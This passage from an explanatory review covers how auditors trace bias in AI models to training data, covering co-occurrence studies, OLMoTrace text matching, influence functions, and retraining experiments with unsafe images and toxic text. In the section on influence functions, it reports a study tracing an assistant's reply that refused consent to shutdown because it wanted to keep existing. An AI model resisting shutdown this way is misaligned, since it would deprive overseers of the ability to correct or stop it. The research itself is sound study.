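| Construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Police and other protective services | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Cleaning | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| All occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The final model has the same overall score as Dolma, 0.25, although Dolma mostly has too few women and the final model over-represents them in most occupations. The score measures distance from an even split in either direction, so an auditor who compared only the averages could wrongly conclude that post-training had no effect. The order of the occupations changed less, and traditionally male jobs still show fewer women than others.

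Thaler and colleagues looked at the post-training data to explain why the model favours women. In the example answers, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male, which is more balanced than Dolma but can't by itself explain the result. In the answer pairs, the rejected answers were more skewed towards men than the accepted ones, so training the model to avoid rejected answers might have pushed it towards women. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining.

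Some of the differences between versions may also come from the method. The pretrained model completed unfinished sentences, while the other two answered questions. The team discarded every text that used no gendered words or used both kinds, so if an assistant wrote "they" for most engineers and "she" for the few others, its engineers would count as heavily female. The team also counted words within sentences in Dolma but classified each of the models' texts as a whole, which could explain part of the apparent amplification in the pretrained model.

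### Other explanations for the correlations

Society shapes both the data and the models, which can produce a correlation without any direct link between them. Suppose that, across occupations, the real share of women correlates at 0.9 with the share of women in a dataset and at 0.9 with the share in a model's images. If nothing else connects the dataset with the model, their shares will still correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an R² of 0.66, about what Girrbach and colleagues found for Stable Diffusion.

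Some of Stable Diffusion's bias may come from outside LAION, because the model processes prompts with a part of OpenAI's CLIP. Seshadri and colleagues say they can't separate that component's biases from LAION's. The CLIP models trained from scratch on LAION-400M had no other training data, so their bias must have come through the dataset, though not necessarily through the co-occurrences that the team counted. One could check whether LAION-400M's statistics predict the bias of models trained on it better than the bias of models trained on other data.

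Models can also learn associations indirectly. Even if a developer balances the images captioned "nurse" by gender, a model may still associate nurses with women if "nurse" often appears with "caring" and "caring" mostly appears with women. Counting only direct co-occurrences would miss these indirect links, which Girrbach and colleagues suggest account for some of the bias their linear fit does not predict. Using a curve instead raised R² by only one to three percentage points, so they expect to learn more from counting indirect links than from more complicated formulas.

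Labelling tools can introduce the same errors on both sides of a comparison. Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP to identify gender in both the training images and the generated ones. One of the three AI models that helped label LAION-400M also labelled Stable Diffusion's output for Girrbach's team. If such a model tends to label anyone in a hard hat as a man, it will do so in both sets, and they will seem to match more closely than they do.

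The choice of test pictures can change the result even when the model and labels stay the same. Al Sahili and colleagues found that when the large OpenCLIP model's dataset grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, its gender skew for crime labels rose from 2.18 to 2.65 on cropped faces but fell from 3.10 to 1.24 on pictures of people in everyday scenes.

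## Tracing a single output back to training documents

An auditor may want to know which training documents led a model to write a particular story about a nurse, which a correlation across hundreds of occupations can't show. Researchers call this problem training data attribution. They mainly approach it by searching the training data for the words of the output, or by calculating how the output would have changed if a given document had been missing. Both approaches need access to the training data, so nearly all of this work uses open models or takes place inside the companies that build closed ones.

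### Finding an answer's words in the training data

The search for matching text uses a suffix array, the sorted index that auditors also use to count phrases. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) applied it to datasets totalling 5 trillion tokens. A short string, "aabaca", shows how it works. The string has six suffixes, one starting at each letter. With positions numbered from 0, the suffixes in alphabetical order are:

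| Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|
| a | 5 |
| aabaca | 0 |
| abaca | 1 |
| aca | 3 |
| baca | 2 |
| ca | 4 |

The suffix array is the right-hand column. The suffixes that begin with "a" fill the first four rows, so "a" occurs four times, at the positions listed in those rows.

Infini-gram does the same with tokens instead of letters. It uses 2 bytes to store each token and 5 bytes for the token's entry in the sorted list. Liu and colleagues indexed a dataset of 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on one machine, and could then count how often a phrase of any length appeared in under 20 milliseconds on average.

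The Allen Institute for AI built a tracing tool on this index. In *OLMoTrace* (2025), Liu, Blanton and colleagues describe how it compares an answer from OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, with all of the model's training data, including the post-training examples. This comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence or contain half a word.
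2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. To do this, it multiplies together the frequencies of a stretch's tokens and prefers the lowest products, which belong to long stretches with rare words. An answer of 458 tokens keeps 23 stretches.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and also merges extracts from the same document.
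5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that favours documents sharing many words, especially rare ones, with the user's question and the answer.

Trying every possible stretch in step 1 would take too long, so the tool starts at each position in the answer and looks up everything from there to the end. The training data almost never contains that whole passage, but the search ends where the passage would belong in the sorted list. One of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest possible beginning with the passage. In the example above, "abab" would fall between "aabaca" and "abaca". It shares one letter with "aabaca" and three with "abaca", so the longest match is "aba".

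In a test on 98 conversations, the search took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer. GPT-4o judged 63% of the first-ranked documents relevant to the conversation, and 55% of the top five. A human expert who rated results from an earlier version found 63% and 46% relevant, respectively.

A match shows that the words were available to the model during training, but it does not show that the model wrote them because of that document, a conclusion Liu and colleagues warn users against drawing. Human writing also matches documents that there is no reason to think the writer had read. In the Infini-gram study, the researchers took documents written by people, chose points in them, and searched a separate dataset of 360 billion tokens for the words leading up to each point. The median match was six tokens long.

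Text matching also misses sources that a model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on computer code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source near the top, because each changed name breaks the match into shorter pieces that many documents share. Text matching would have similar difficulty tracing a fact that a model learned from paraphrases or translations.

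### The leave-one-out question and the influence formula

To claim that a document caused an output, a researcher has to ask what the model would have produced without it. The direct test is to remove the document, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Testing every document this way would take one training run per document. An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate how removing a document would change the output. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and researchers began applying it to neural networks in 2017.

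Let L(z, θ) be the loss on document z of a model with weights θ. The loss is low when the model predicts the document well. Training looks for the weights θ* that minimise the average loss over all N documents. Now suppose one document z gets a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε to −1/N cancels the document's share of the average, which is the same as removing it.

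The gradient, written ∇L, is a list of slopes, one for each weight in the model. Each slope tells how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. At the lowest point of a curve the slope is zero, so the best weights for a given ε, written θ(ε), satisfy

(1/N) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

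H is the Hessian, which measures the curvature of the average loss. It is a table of how much each slope of the loss changes as each weight changes. Where the loss curves sharply, one document can't move the weights far, because moving them would quickly raise the average loss across the other documents. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this by shrinking the document's effect in directions where the loss curves sharply and enlarging it where the loss curves only slightly.

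An auditor wants to know about an answer q, not about weights. The influence of document z on the log-probability of q is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The symbol ᵀ means multiplying the two lists on either side entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive score means that extra weight on z makes the answer more likely. Removing z changes the log-probability by about −I(z, q)/N.

### A worked example with four numbers

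The simplest "model" is a single number θ that summarises a dataset, with the loss ½(θ − z)². The value that minimises the average loss is the mean. For the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, this is 4. The formula predicts the effect of removing the 10 as follows:

- The slope of the loss for z = 10 is θ − z = 4 − 10 = −6.
- The slope rises by 1 whenever θ rises by 1, so H = 1.
- The estimate therefore moves at a rate of dθ/dε = −(−6)/1 = 6.
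- Removal means ε = −1/4, which gives a shift of 6 × (−1/4) = −1.5.

Removing 10 from the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 lowers their mean from 4 to 2, but the formula predicts a fall of only 1.5. The formula falls short because it keeps the curvature fixed at 1, while removing one of the four numbers lowers it to ¾ (and 1.5 / 0.75 = 2). With N numbers, the formula gives (N − 1)/N of the true shift, so for a dataset of a million numbers it would be almost exact. The calculation is harder for neural networks, partly because the curvature matrix, H, is so large.

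### Approximations for large models

The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has a billion times a billion entries, far too many to store. Researchers use several approximations:

- *Gradient similarity* ignores curvature altogether. It gives a document a high score if its gradient points in the same direction as the answer's.
- *TrackStar* compresses each gradient into a much shorter list. It then estimates the curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together, treating blocks of the network separately.
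- *K-FAC* treats the layers of the network as independent. Within a layer, it also assumes that the incoming signals are unrelated to the gradients at the output. It can then replace one huge table with two small ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this means two tables of a million entries each instead of one with a trillion. A refined version called EK-FAC corrects some of the resulting error.

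Once a researcher has computed H⁻¹∇L(q) for an answer, scoring a document only requires computing its gradient and taking the dot product of the two. But ranking all the billions of documents in a pretraining dataset for a single answer takes about as much computation as pretraining the model, so researchers usually score a sample.

### The first large applications

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC to estimate influence in Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with a maximum of 300 million in earlier influence studies. They traced one reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying it would like to continue existing and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue"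 and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passages included a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer asks its departing crew why they can't stay, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert.

The researchers concluded that larger models draw on training text in more abstract ways, and found that influence was spread over many passages. An odd weakness of the scores was that they fell to almost nothing when a training passage contained the key phrases of the question and answer in reverse order.

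The shared theme of survival is the researchers' interpretation, made after seeing the passages. They did not remove the passages and retrain the model to see whether it would still refuse. The reply also came from a post-trained model, while the scores cover only pretraining data.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied EK-FAC to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01%, for its answer.

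| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

For the mathematical questions, the influential documents often showed how to solve the same type of problem. For example, code or formulas for calculating the slope of a line were among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others. Ruis and colleagues infer that the models had learned a procedure instead of looking up answers.

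The low figures for factual questions, 30% to 55%, don't cleanly measure how often influence scores miss the true source. The sample held only 2.5 billion tokens, so it may not have contained a document with the answer to some questions. The researchers also chose questions so that each model answered half of them wrongly, and they gave the larger model more obscure ones, such as the year in which Yale's Beinecke Library opened.

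In 2025, Tyler Chang and colleagues directly compared TrackStar, which they developed, with BM25 keyword search. BM25 was better at retrieving documents that state a given fact, according to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026). This is a poor result for a method that needs so much computation, but retrieving documents that support an answer isn't quite the same task as finding those that shaped it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls these corroborative and contributive attribution. A page that never mentions Paris could still help a model complete "The capital of France is" by teaching it that such sentences end in the name of a city.

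### A controlled test of influence scores

Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test to separate these possibilities. They chose a property, such as a grammatical rule, then trained one model on the full data and another on the same data without any sentence that showed the property. If only the first model learned the property, it must have learned it from the removed sentences. They then checked whether influence scores for that model identified those sentences.

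The models had the same design as GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers tested four grammatical rules and a set of facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and paired each test sentence with a wrong version. They scored about 5 million training sentences by how much more each influenced the correct version than the wrong one, then counted how many of the top ten showed the rule or fact being tested.

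The table gives the best result among gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC for models trained on about 5 billion tokens.

| Property | Correct and wrong versions | Top ten with the property | BM25 keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / all cars | up to 86% | lower |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | up to 51% | lower |
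| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | up to 51% | about the same |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / herself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | Paris is in France / Germany | 35% | lower |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | Paris is in France / Germany | 26% | lower |

Keyword search works perfectly for reflexive pronouns because the two versions differ by a single word, which it can look up. It does badly on facts for the same reason. The versions differ by the word "France", so it retrieves any sentence about France. When the researchers ranked sentences by the correct version alone, keyword search did much better on facts, which fits Chang's earlier result.

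K-FAC worked best for all four grammatical rules, and TrackStar worked best for facts. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest method. Many high-scoring sentences without the property were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten results mentioned only one of the two names involved and 19% mentioned both. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." were also common, and probably scored highly because the method gives extra weight to a name in a very short text.

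The filtering lowered accuracy much more for grammar than for facts. In the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on words that need a negative fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on facts fell by less than 4 percentage points, even though the researchers had removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names. Only 52 facts for one model and 261 for the other were answered correctly by the full version but not by the filtered one. Models may pick up facts from scattered hints or guess them from general patterns.

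Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and the models are tiny by current standards. Outside an experiment, an auditor often has no wrong version to compare with. Without one, the ranking still worked for question word order, quantifiers and facts, but not for the other two rules. The test measured whether high-scoring sentences have the right property, but not whether removing the ten highest-scoring sentences would change the model.

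### Removing the documents that score highest

Other researchers have tested whether removal has the predicted effect, with weaker results. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how four open-weight models learn to decline unanswerable questions during fine-tuning, a short period of further training on example answers. They used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of examples that should most encourage or discourage this behaviour, then deleted them or doubled their weight and retrained. The effects were inconsistent and sometimes the opposite of those predicted.

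When the researchers instead rewrote the answers in the same examples, behaviour changed strongly in the intended direction, and more than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples. The scores were therefore useful for finding examples with unusual power over the behaviour, but they did not correctly predict the effect of removing those examples, which is what influence functions are meant to estimate.

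Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Zachary Coalson and colleagues that is closer to the concerns of a bias audit. The team used EK-FAC to find the documents that made a small language model produce toxic text. Dropping the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Many high scores came from common function words or from a single unusual word in a harmless document. The team then got better results by scoring individual words in context instead of whole documents. Training the model to avoid the small share of words most closely tied to toxicity reduced toxic output to between a tenth and a quarter of its previous level.

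### Objections to the formula

The derivation assumes that training has reached the exact minimum of the loss, but developers stop earlier to save money and to avoid fitting the data too closely. Large networks also have many equally good settings of their weights, so the curvature in some directions is zero and H has no inverse. Researchers get around this by using a version of H with no negative curvature and adding a small constant to it. Grosse and colleagues explain that the formula then estimates something narrower, which is how the model would shift if training put slightly more emphasis on one document while keeping the model's weights and other predictions close to where they are. They checked their approximations against this narrower quantity, not against retraining from scratch. They expect the method to miss large reorganisations inside a model during training.

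Random variation between training runs also makes it hard to measure a single document's effect. Two models trained on the same data in different orders will give somewhat different answers. If removing one document changes an answer by less than this variation, even a perfect leave-one-out experiment can't detect the effect without a great many runs.

Scores for single documents also don't add up to the effect of a group. Suppose exactly two documents state a fact, and either one is enough for a model to learn it. Removing one changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero, but removing both stops the model from learning the fact. An auditor who added up the scores would conclude that neither document mattered.

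Two auditors using different attribution methods could trace the same output to largely different documents. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Methods based on the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately in how they ranked documents, but those based on different kinds agreed little.

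### Following the training run step by step

Trajectory methods avoid the assumption that training reached a minimum. They ask what would have happened if the developer had left document z out of the one training step, s, in which it appeared, and had kept every later step the same. The rise in the loss on answer q is approximately

ηₛ ∇L(q, θ_T)ᵀ [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1})] ∇L(z, θₛ).

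Here θₛ are the weights at step s, θ_T are the final weights, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The gradient on the right determines how the document initially changed the weights. Each factor in the square brackets describes how a later step alters that change, usually shrinking it in directions where the loss curves steeply. The formula contains no matrix inverse, so it works even if the loss never reached its minimum.

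*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that existing versions of trajectory-based attribution assumed training uses plain gradient steps. Nearly all developers instead use an algorithm called AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight and carries momentum from one step to the next. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared its scores with real retraining. For GPT-2, the rank correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate they tried. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, it rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

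These are large improvements, but the runs were short. Errors build up with every step between the document's appearance and the end of training, so full pretraining would be much harder. The score is also defined with all the other steps kept the same, which removes random variation, so it describes one run and may not hold for another on the same data.

### Choosing a different target

Another reply is to change what the formula measures. The usual target is the probability of the exact words in an answer, most of which have nothing to do with the trait an auditor is studying. Kowal and colleagues showed in 2026 that this target tends to pick out documents about the general subject of a question. Sindlinger and colleagues reported that a target based on the trait itself recovered the relevant examples more directly. With this target, an auditor of the nurse story would look for documents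 that influence how strongly the model associates nurses with women, rather than documents that resemble the story.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied the formula to individual parts of a network. They studied induction heads, components that help a model continue a repeated pattern. In small models from the Pythia family, they identified the training samples that most influenced these heads and retrained the models without them. Removing 10% or less of the samples delayed the heads' development, while removing the same number at random had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the influential samples sped up development. But the heads eventually became about as strong as in the original models, so their development did not depend on any small set of samples.

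### Models trained to name their sources

A developer can also build tracing into a model during training. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of five fine-tuning datasets its own tag. The datasets included medical questions, questions about invented authors and examples of harmful requests. They trained the model on each example both in its normal form and with a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. The trained model adds a tag to its answer only when a developer includes the marker.

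DebugLM named the right dataset for about 96% of new questions, averaged over the five datasets, with each of the two 8-billion-parameter models the researchers tried. It could also distinguish 199 authors within one dataset. When a question required knowledge from two sources, both correct tags appeared among ten sampled answers in more than 99% of cases.

These figures don't show that the tagged dataset caused the answer. The model learned to predict which dataset a question and answer belong to, which it could do by recognising the subject. A separate billion-parameter classifier that had no part in producing the answers did slightly better on the main test, at about 98%. To show causation, the researchers would need to retrain the model without a tagged dataset and check that the answers carrying its tag change.

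The method also can't help with models that developers trained without tags. Mo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources. A model could easily learn one tag for a whole web corpus, but that tag would give an auditor almost no information about where on the web a bias came from.

### A bias spread over millions of documents

A group of documents can be the whole cause of a model's preference even when the leave-one-out effect of each document is practically zero. Suppose that a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 88% of the time and "he" 12% of the time, and that a million documents contributed equally to this preference. If their effects add up on the log-odds scale, removing one document lowers the chance of "she" by about 0.00002 percentage points, which is far below the variation between training runs. Removing all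 million would produce an even split.

Text matching is no better suited to this case. Phrases such as "the nurse said that she" consist of common words, so OLMoTrace would probably discard them in favour of more distinctive ones. If it kept one, it would show at most ten documents, picked at random from those that contain the phrase.

An experiment with invented facts confirms that repetition makes attribution harder. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model made-up facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. They varied how many differently worded documents stated each fact. With one document per fact, an attribution method called TRAK found about 90% of the true sources. With 50 per fact, it found fewer than 10%. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search remained strong,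 but only because the facts contained unique invented names, which stereotypes lack.

The standard loss is part of the problem. If a model gives the next token a probability p, the gradient for that token contains the factor 1 − p, which is 0.01 for a token predicted with 99% confidence and 0.5 for one predicted with 50% confidence. As a model learns something better, the documents that taught it therefore become harder to identify. Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with one that lacks this factor, and scored each document only by its highest-scoring tokens. This raised the share of true sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. The improvement is encouraging for widely repeated content, but nobody has shown that it carries over from 50 documents to millions.

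Writing style is more comparable to social bias, because it too is spread over many passages. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model slightly towards a generated text and, separately, slightly away from it. They then looked for the training passages whose loss differed most between the two versions. To test the result, they trained the original model for one step on the selected passages and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. For factual text, the best passage alone had a larger effect than the top 20 together, whereas for literary style the top 20 had almost five times the effect of the best one. In a small check on four texts, retraining without the selected passages also raised the loss more than retraining without those chosen by other methods.

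An auditor studying bias can therefore learn more from groups of documents than from the ten highest-scoring ones. For the nurse example, they could score a large sample of documents by how much each one favours "she" over "he", then compare the average scores of news sites, recruitment pages and fiction. If recruitment pages stood out, the auditor would have a reason to retrain a model with those pages removed or balanced. The comparison wouldn't estimate the pages' total effect, because the scores of individual documents can't simply be added together.

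Such a comparison also has to include the stages of training that shaped the output. Grosse's and Ruis's teams scored only pretraining documents. In OLMo 7B, post-training turned a model that under-represented women in most occupations into one that over-represented them. Pretraining scores alone could therefore point to documents that explain the opposite of the finished assistant's behaviour.

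## Training models on altered data to test cause and effect

Researchers use correlations and influence scores to identify which part of the training data may cause a behaviour. To test whether it does, they change that part and retrain the model.

### How a retraining experiment works

The researcher trains several models on each version of the dataset, keeping the network design, number of training steps and settings fixed and using the same set of random seeds for both versions. A seed is a number that determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training documents. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' averages. With n runs on each version and a standard deviation of s between runs on the same data, the standard error of the effect is about s√(2/n). A difference of less than twice the standard error could easily be due to chance.

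Removing documents leaves a gap in the data. If a researcher removes recruitment pages to see whether a model still associates nurses with women, and fills the gap with fiction, the experiment measures the combined effect of removing the recruitment pages and adding the fiction. Repeating randomly chosen documents from the rest of the dataset is a more neutral way to fill the gap.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) reports that training one model with 6.9 billion parameters took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. Many researchers therefore start from a finished model and either continue its pretraining, which means training it further on ordinary documents, or fine-tune it on example answers. This takes little enough computing to try on large models, but it's a weaker test of where a behaviour came from because the model has already learned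 from the original data. The researcher can measure the effect of adding material but not of leaving it out. Documents at the end of training may also have a different effect from the same documents scattered throughout it.

### When bias appears during training

Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Most came from the open OLMo 2 and Pythia families, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters.

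The tests consist of sentence pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The bias score is the percentage of pairs for which

log P(stereotyped sentence) / its length > log P(other sentence) / its length,

where P is the probability the model gives the sentence. A score of 50% means no overall preference. One set of pairs, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,677 pairs and covers ten kinds of bias. The other, StereoSet, has 2,106 pairs and covers four.

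In OLMo 2 1B, a model with a billion parameters, the scores rose most sharply within the first 130,000 of 1.9 million pretraining steps, or 6.82%. A separate run from the same starting weights shows the rise in more detail. In that run, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46% before training to 58% after 20,000 steps, about 1% of full pretraining. The model's general language ability improved over the same period, and both then levelled off.

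Developers usually shuffle pretraining data, so the model would probably have learned the same stereotypes from a later portion. The timing therefore doesn't mean that the documents in the first 7% of training are especially responsible for them.

Yahia and colleagues also tracked when the correlation between stereotyped preferences and word co-occurrence appears during training. For each pair, they counted how often the group's name appeared within 40 words of the stereotyped term and of the alternative, and compared the two using pointwise mutual information. The models' preferences did not correlate positively with these differences before training, but they did from step 2,000 onwards. This held for both sets of pairs and both model families, even after the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length. The result fits the idea that models learn stereotypes as part of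 learning which words go together, but the evidence is correlational because the researchers did not change the word counts to see whether the preferences would change too.

Post-training made little difference to the overall scores. The average strength of stereotyped preferences about professions rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 1B and 9.7% in a small Qwen model, but fell by 8.9% in a small Llama model. To compare the pretrained and post-trained versions internally, the researchers scrambled a model's representation of the group's name, which weakened the stereotyped preference. They then restored part of the model's internal activity using a copy from one version or the other. Both copies restored the preference about equally well, so post-training seems to have left the underlying representation in place.

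Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires intervention during pretraining. Their evidence does not fully support this, because they studied ordinary post-training, not training aimed at stereotypes. A stereotype could also persist in the probabilities a model gives to sentences but rarely appear in an assistant's answers, and post-training did reverse the gender skew in OLMo 7B's texts about most occupations.

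### Twenty-five data recipes and ten random seeds

Yahia and colleagues used 25 existing models from the DataDecide project to test the effect of the data itself. Each model has a billion parameters and was trained in a single run on 100 billion tokens. The models differ only in their data. Five use Dolma, DCLM (a filtered Common Crawl dataset) or a mixture of the two.

| Training data | StereoSet bias score | 95% confidence interval |
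|---|---|---|
| Dolma only | 60.97% | 58.89–63.05% |
| 25% DCLM, 75% Dolma | 61.82% | 59.75–63.89% |
| 50% DCLM, 50% Dolma | 61.40% | 59.32–63.47% |
| 75% DCLM, 25% Dolma | 63.49% | 61.43–65.54% |
| DCLM only | 61.92% | 59.85–63.99% |

If each dataset contributed to the bias in proportion to its share, every mixture would score between 60.97% and 61.92%, but the mixture with 75% DCLM scores higher than either dataset alone. A researcher who saw only these results might look for ways the two datasets reinforce each other's stereotypes.

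Random variation could explain the result just as well. The confidence intervals overlap, and they cover only uncertainty from the choice of test sentences. To measure variation between training runs, Yahia and colleagues tested ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters, trained on the same data with different seeds. The models' StereoSet scores ranged from 56.55% to 59.50%, with a standard deviation of 0.84 points. If the DataDecide models vary by the same amount, five runs on identical data would differ by at least as much as the five in the table about 20% of the time.

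Scores for a single kind of bias vary much more. On the CrowS-Pairs sentences about physical appearance, the ten models ranged from 45.83% to 65.28%, a gap of 19.44 points. Judged on its own, the lowest-scoring model would seem to lean slightly against stereotypes about appearance, and the highest-scoring model would seem strongly biased towards them. A researcher who trained one model before changing the data and one after could therefore report a large improvement even if the change had no effect.

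The problem is largely due to the small number of test sentences. Only 72 pairs are about appearance, so the gap of 19.44 points comes from 14 pairs. The standard deviation between seeds, 5.91 points, is about what tossing a coin for each pair would produce. To measure a change in this score to within 5 points, a researcher would need about 11 runs on each version of the data. Measuring a change in the overall StereoSet score to within 1 point would take about six.

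Many of the differences between recipes are equally hard to interpret. Removing Reddit text from Dolma brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the 10% of pages that one quality classifier rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one web dataset and lowered it by 1.85 for DCLM.

Results were more consistent for the four recipes that filter DCLM with FineWeb-Edu's educational classifier. All four models scored lower than the unfiltered DCLM model on both tests. With the strictest filter, which kept the top 3%, the CrowS-Pairs score was 52.00%, compared with 59.15% for the unfiltered model. That drop is nearly twice the range between the ten seeds. However, all four comparisons rely on the same single unfiltered run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

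### Adding unsafe images to an image generator's data

Friedrich and colleagues altered the data more precisely. They started with 7.9 million AI-generated images. A classifier flagged 96,000 of these (1.2%) as unsafe, including images of nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm. They then trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on seven versions of the dataset, for the same number of steps each time. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to produce unsafe images.

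| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images, including copies | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

More unsafe training images led to more unsafe output, though the effect levelled off. When the researchers repeated the 0%, 1.2% and 9.6% versions with a second seed, the results differed by less than 0.4 points, far less than the differences between versions. This is good evidence that the unsafe images caused the increase.

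The table also separates the effect of the number of unsafe images from that of their proportion. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output in a dataset of 7.9 million images but 26.2% in a dataset of 1 million. With the proportion fixed at 1.2%, cutting the dataset from 7.9 million images to 1 million made no statistically significant difference. The model sees each image more often in a smaller dataset, so repetition could also have raised unsafe output. To check, the researchers doubled the training time for a model trained on data with 0.6% unsafe images, and its unsafe output barely changed, from 18.4% to 18.8%.

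When 1.2% of the training data was unsafe images, 20.6% of the model's output was unsafe, compared with 16.6% for a model trained without those images. The unsafe images therefore added 4 percentage points. The paper overstates the effect by comparing 20.6% with 1.2% and calling it a 17-fold amplification. The increase appeared only with prompts designed to produce unsafe images. With ordinary prompts, every model's rate was about 1%.

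Images that the filter missed explain little of the remaining 16.6%. When the researchers removed every image that any of four classifiers considered unsafe, the rate fell only to 13.6%. A model trained on filtered photographs and other real images from the web had a higher rate, 23.1%. The model can probably combine things it learned from separate, safe images. Replacing the component that reads the prompt with a version of CLIP trained to suppress unsafe meanings helped more than stricter filtering, with a rate of 9.6%.

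The effect of unsafe training data also depended on the type of content. It was clearest for nudity and sexual images, but the researchers found no significant correlation for hate or self-harm. The experiment therefore doesn't show that hateful images in a dataset like LAION-5B make a generator produce hateful images. The experiment also didn't include illegal material.

### Adding toxic text to a language model's data

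Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether filtering toxic text out of training data could make a language model harder to control later. They trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, with two runs at each level.

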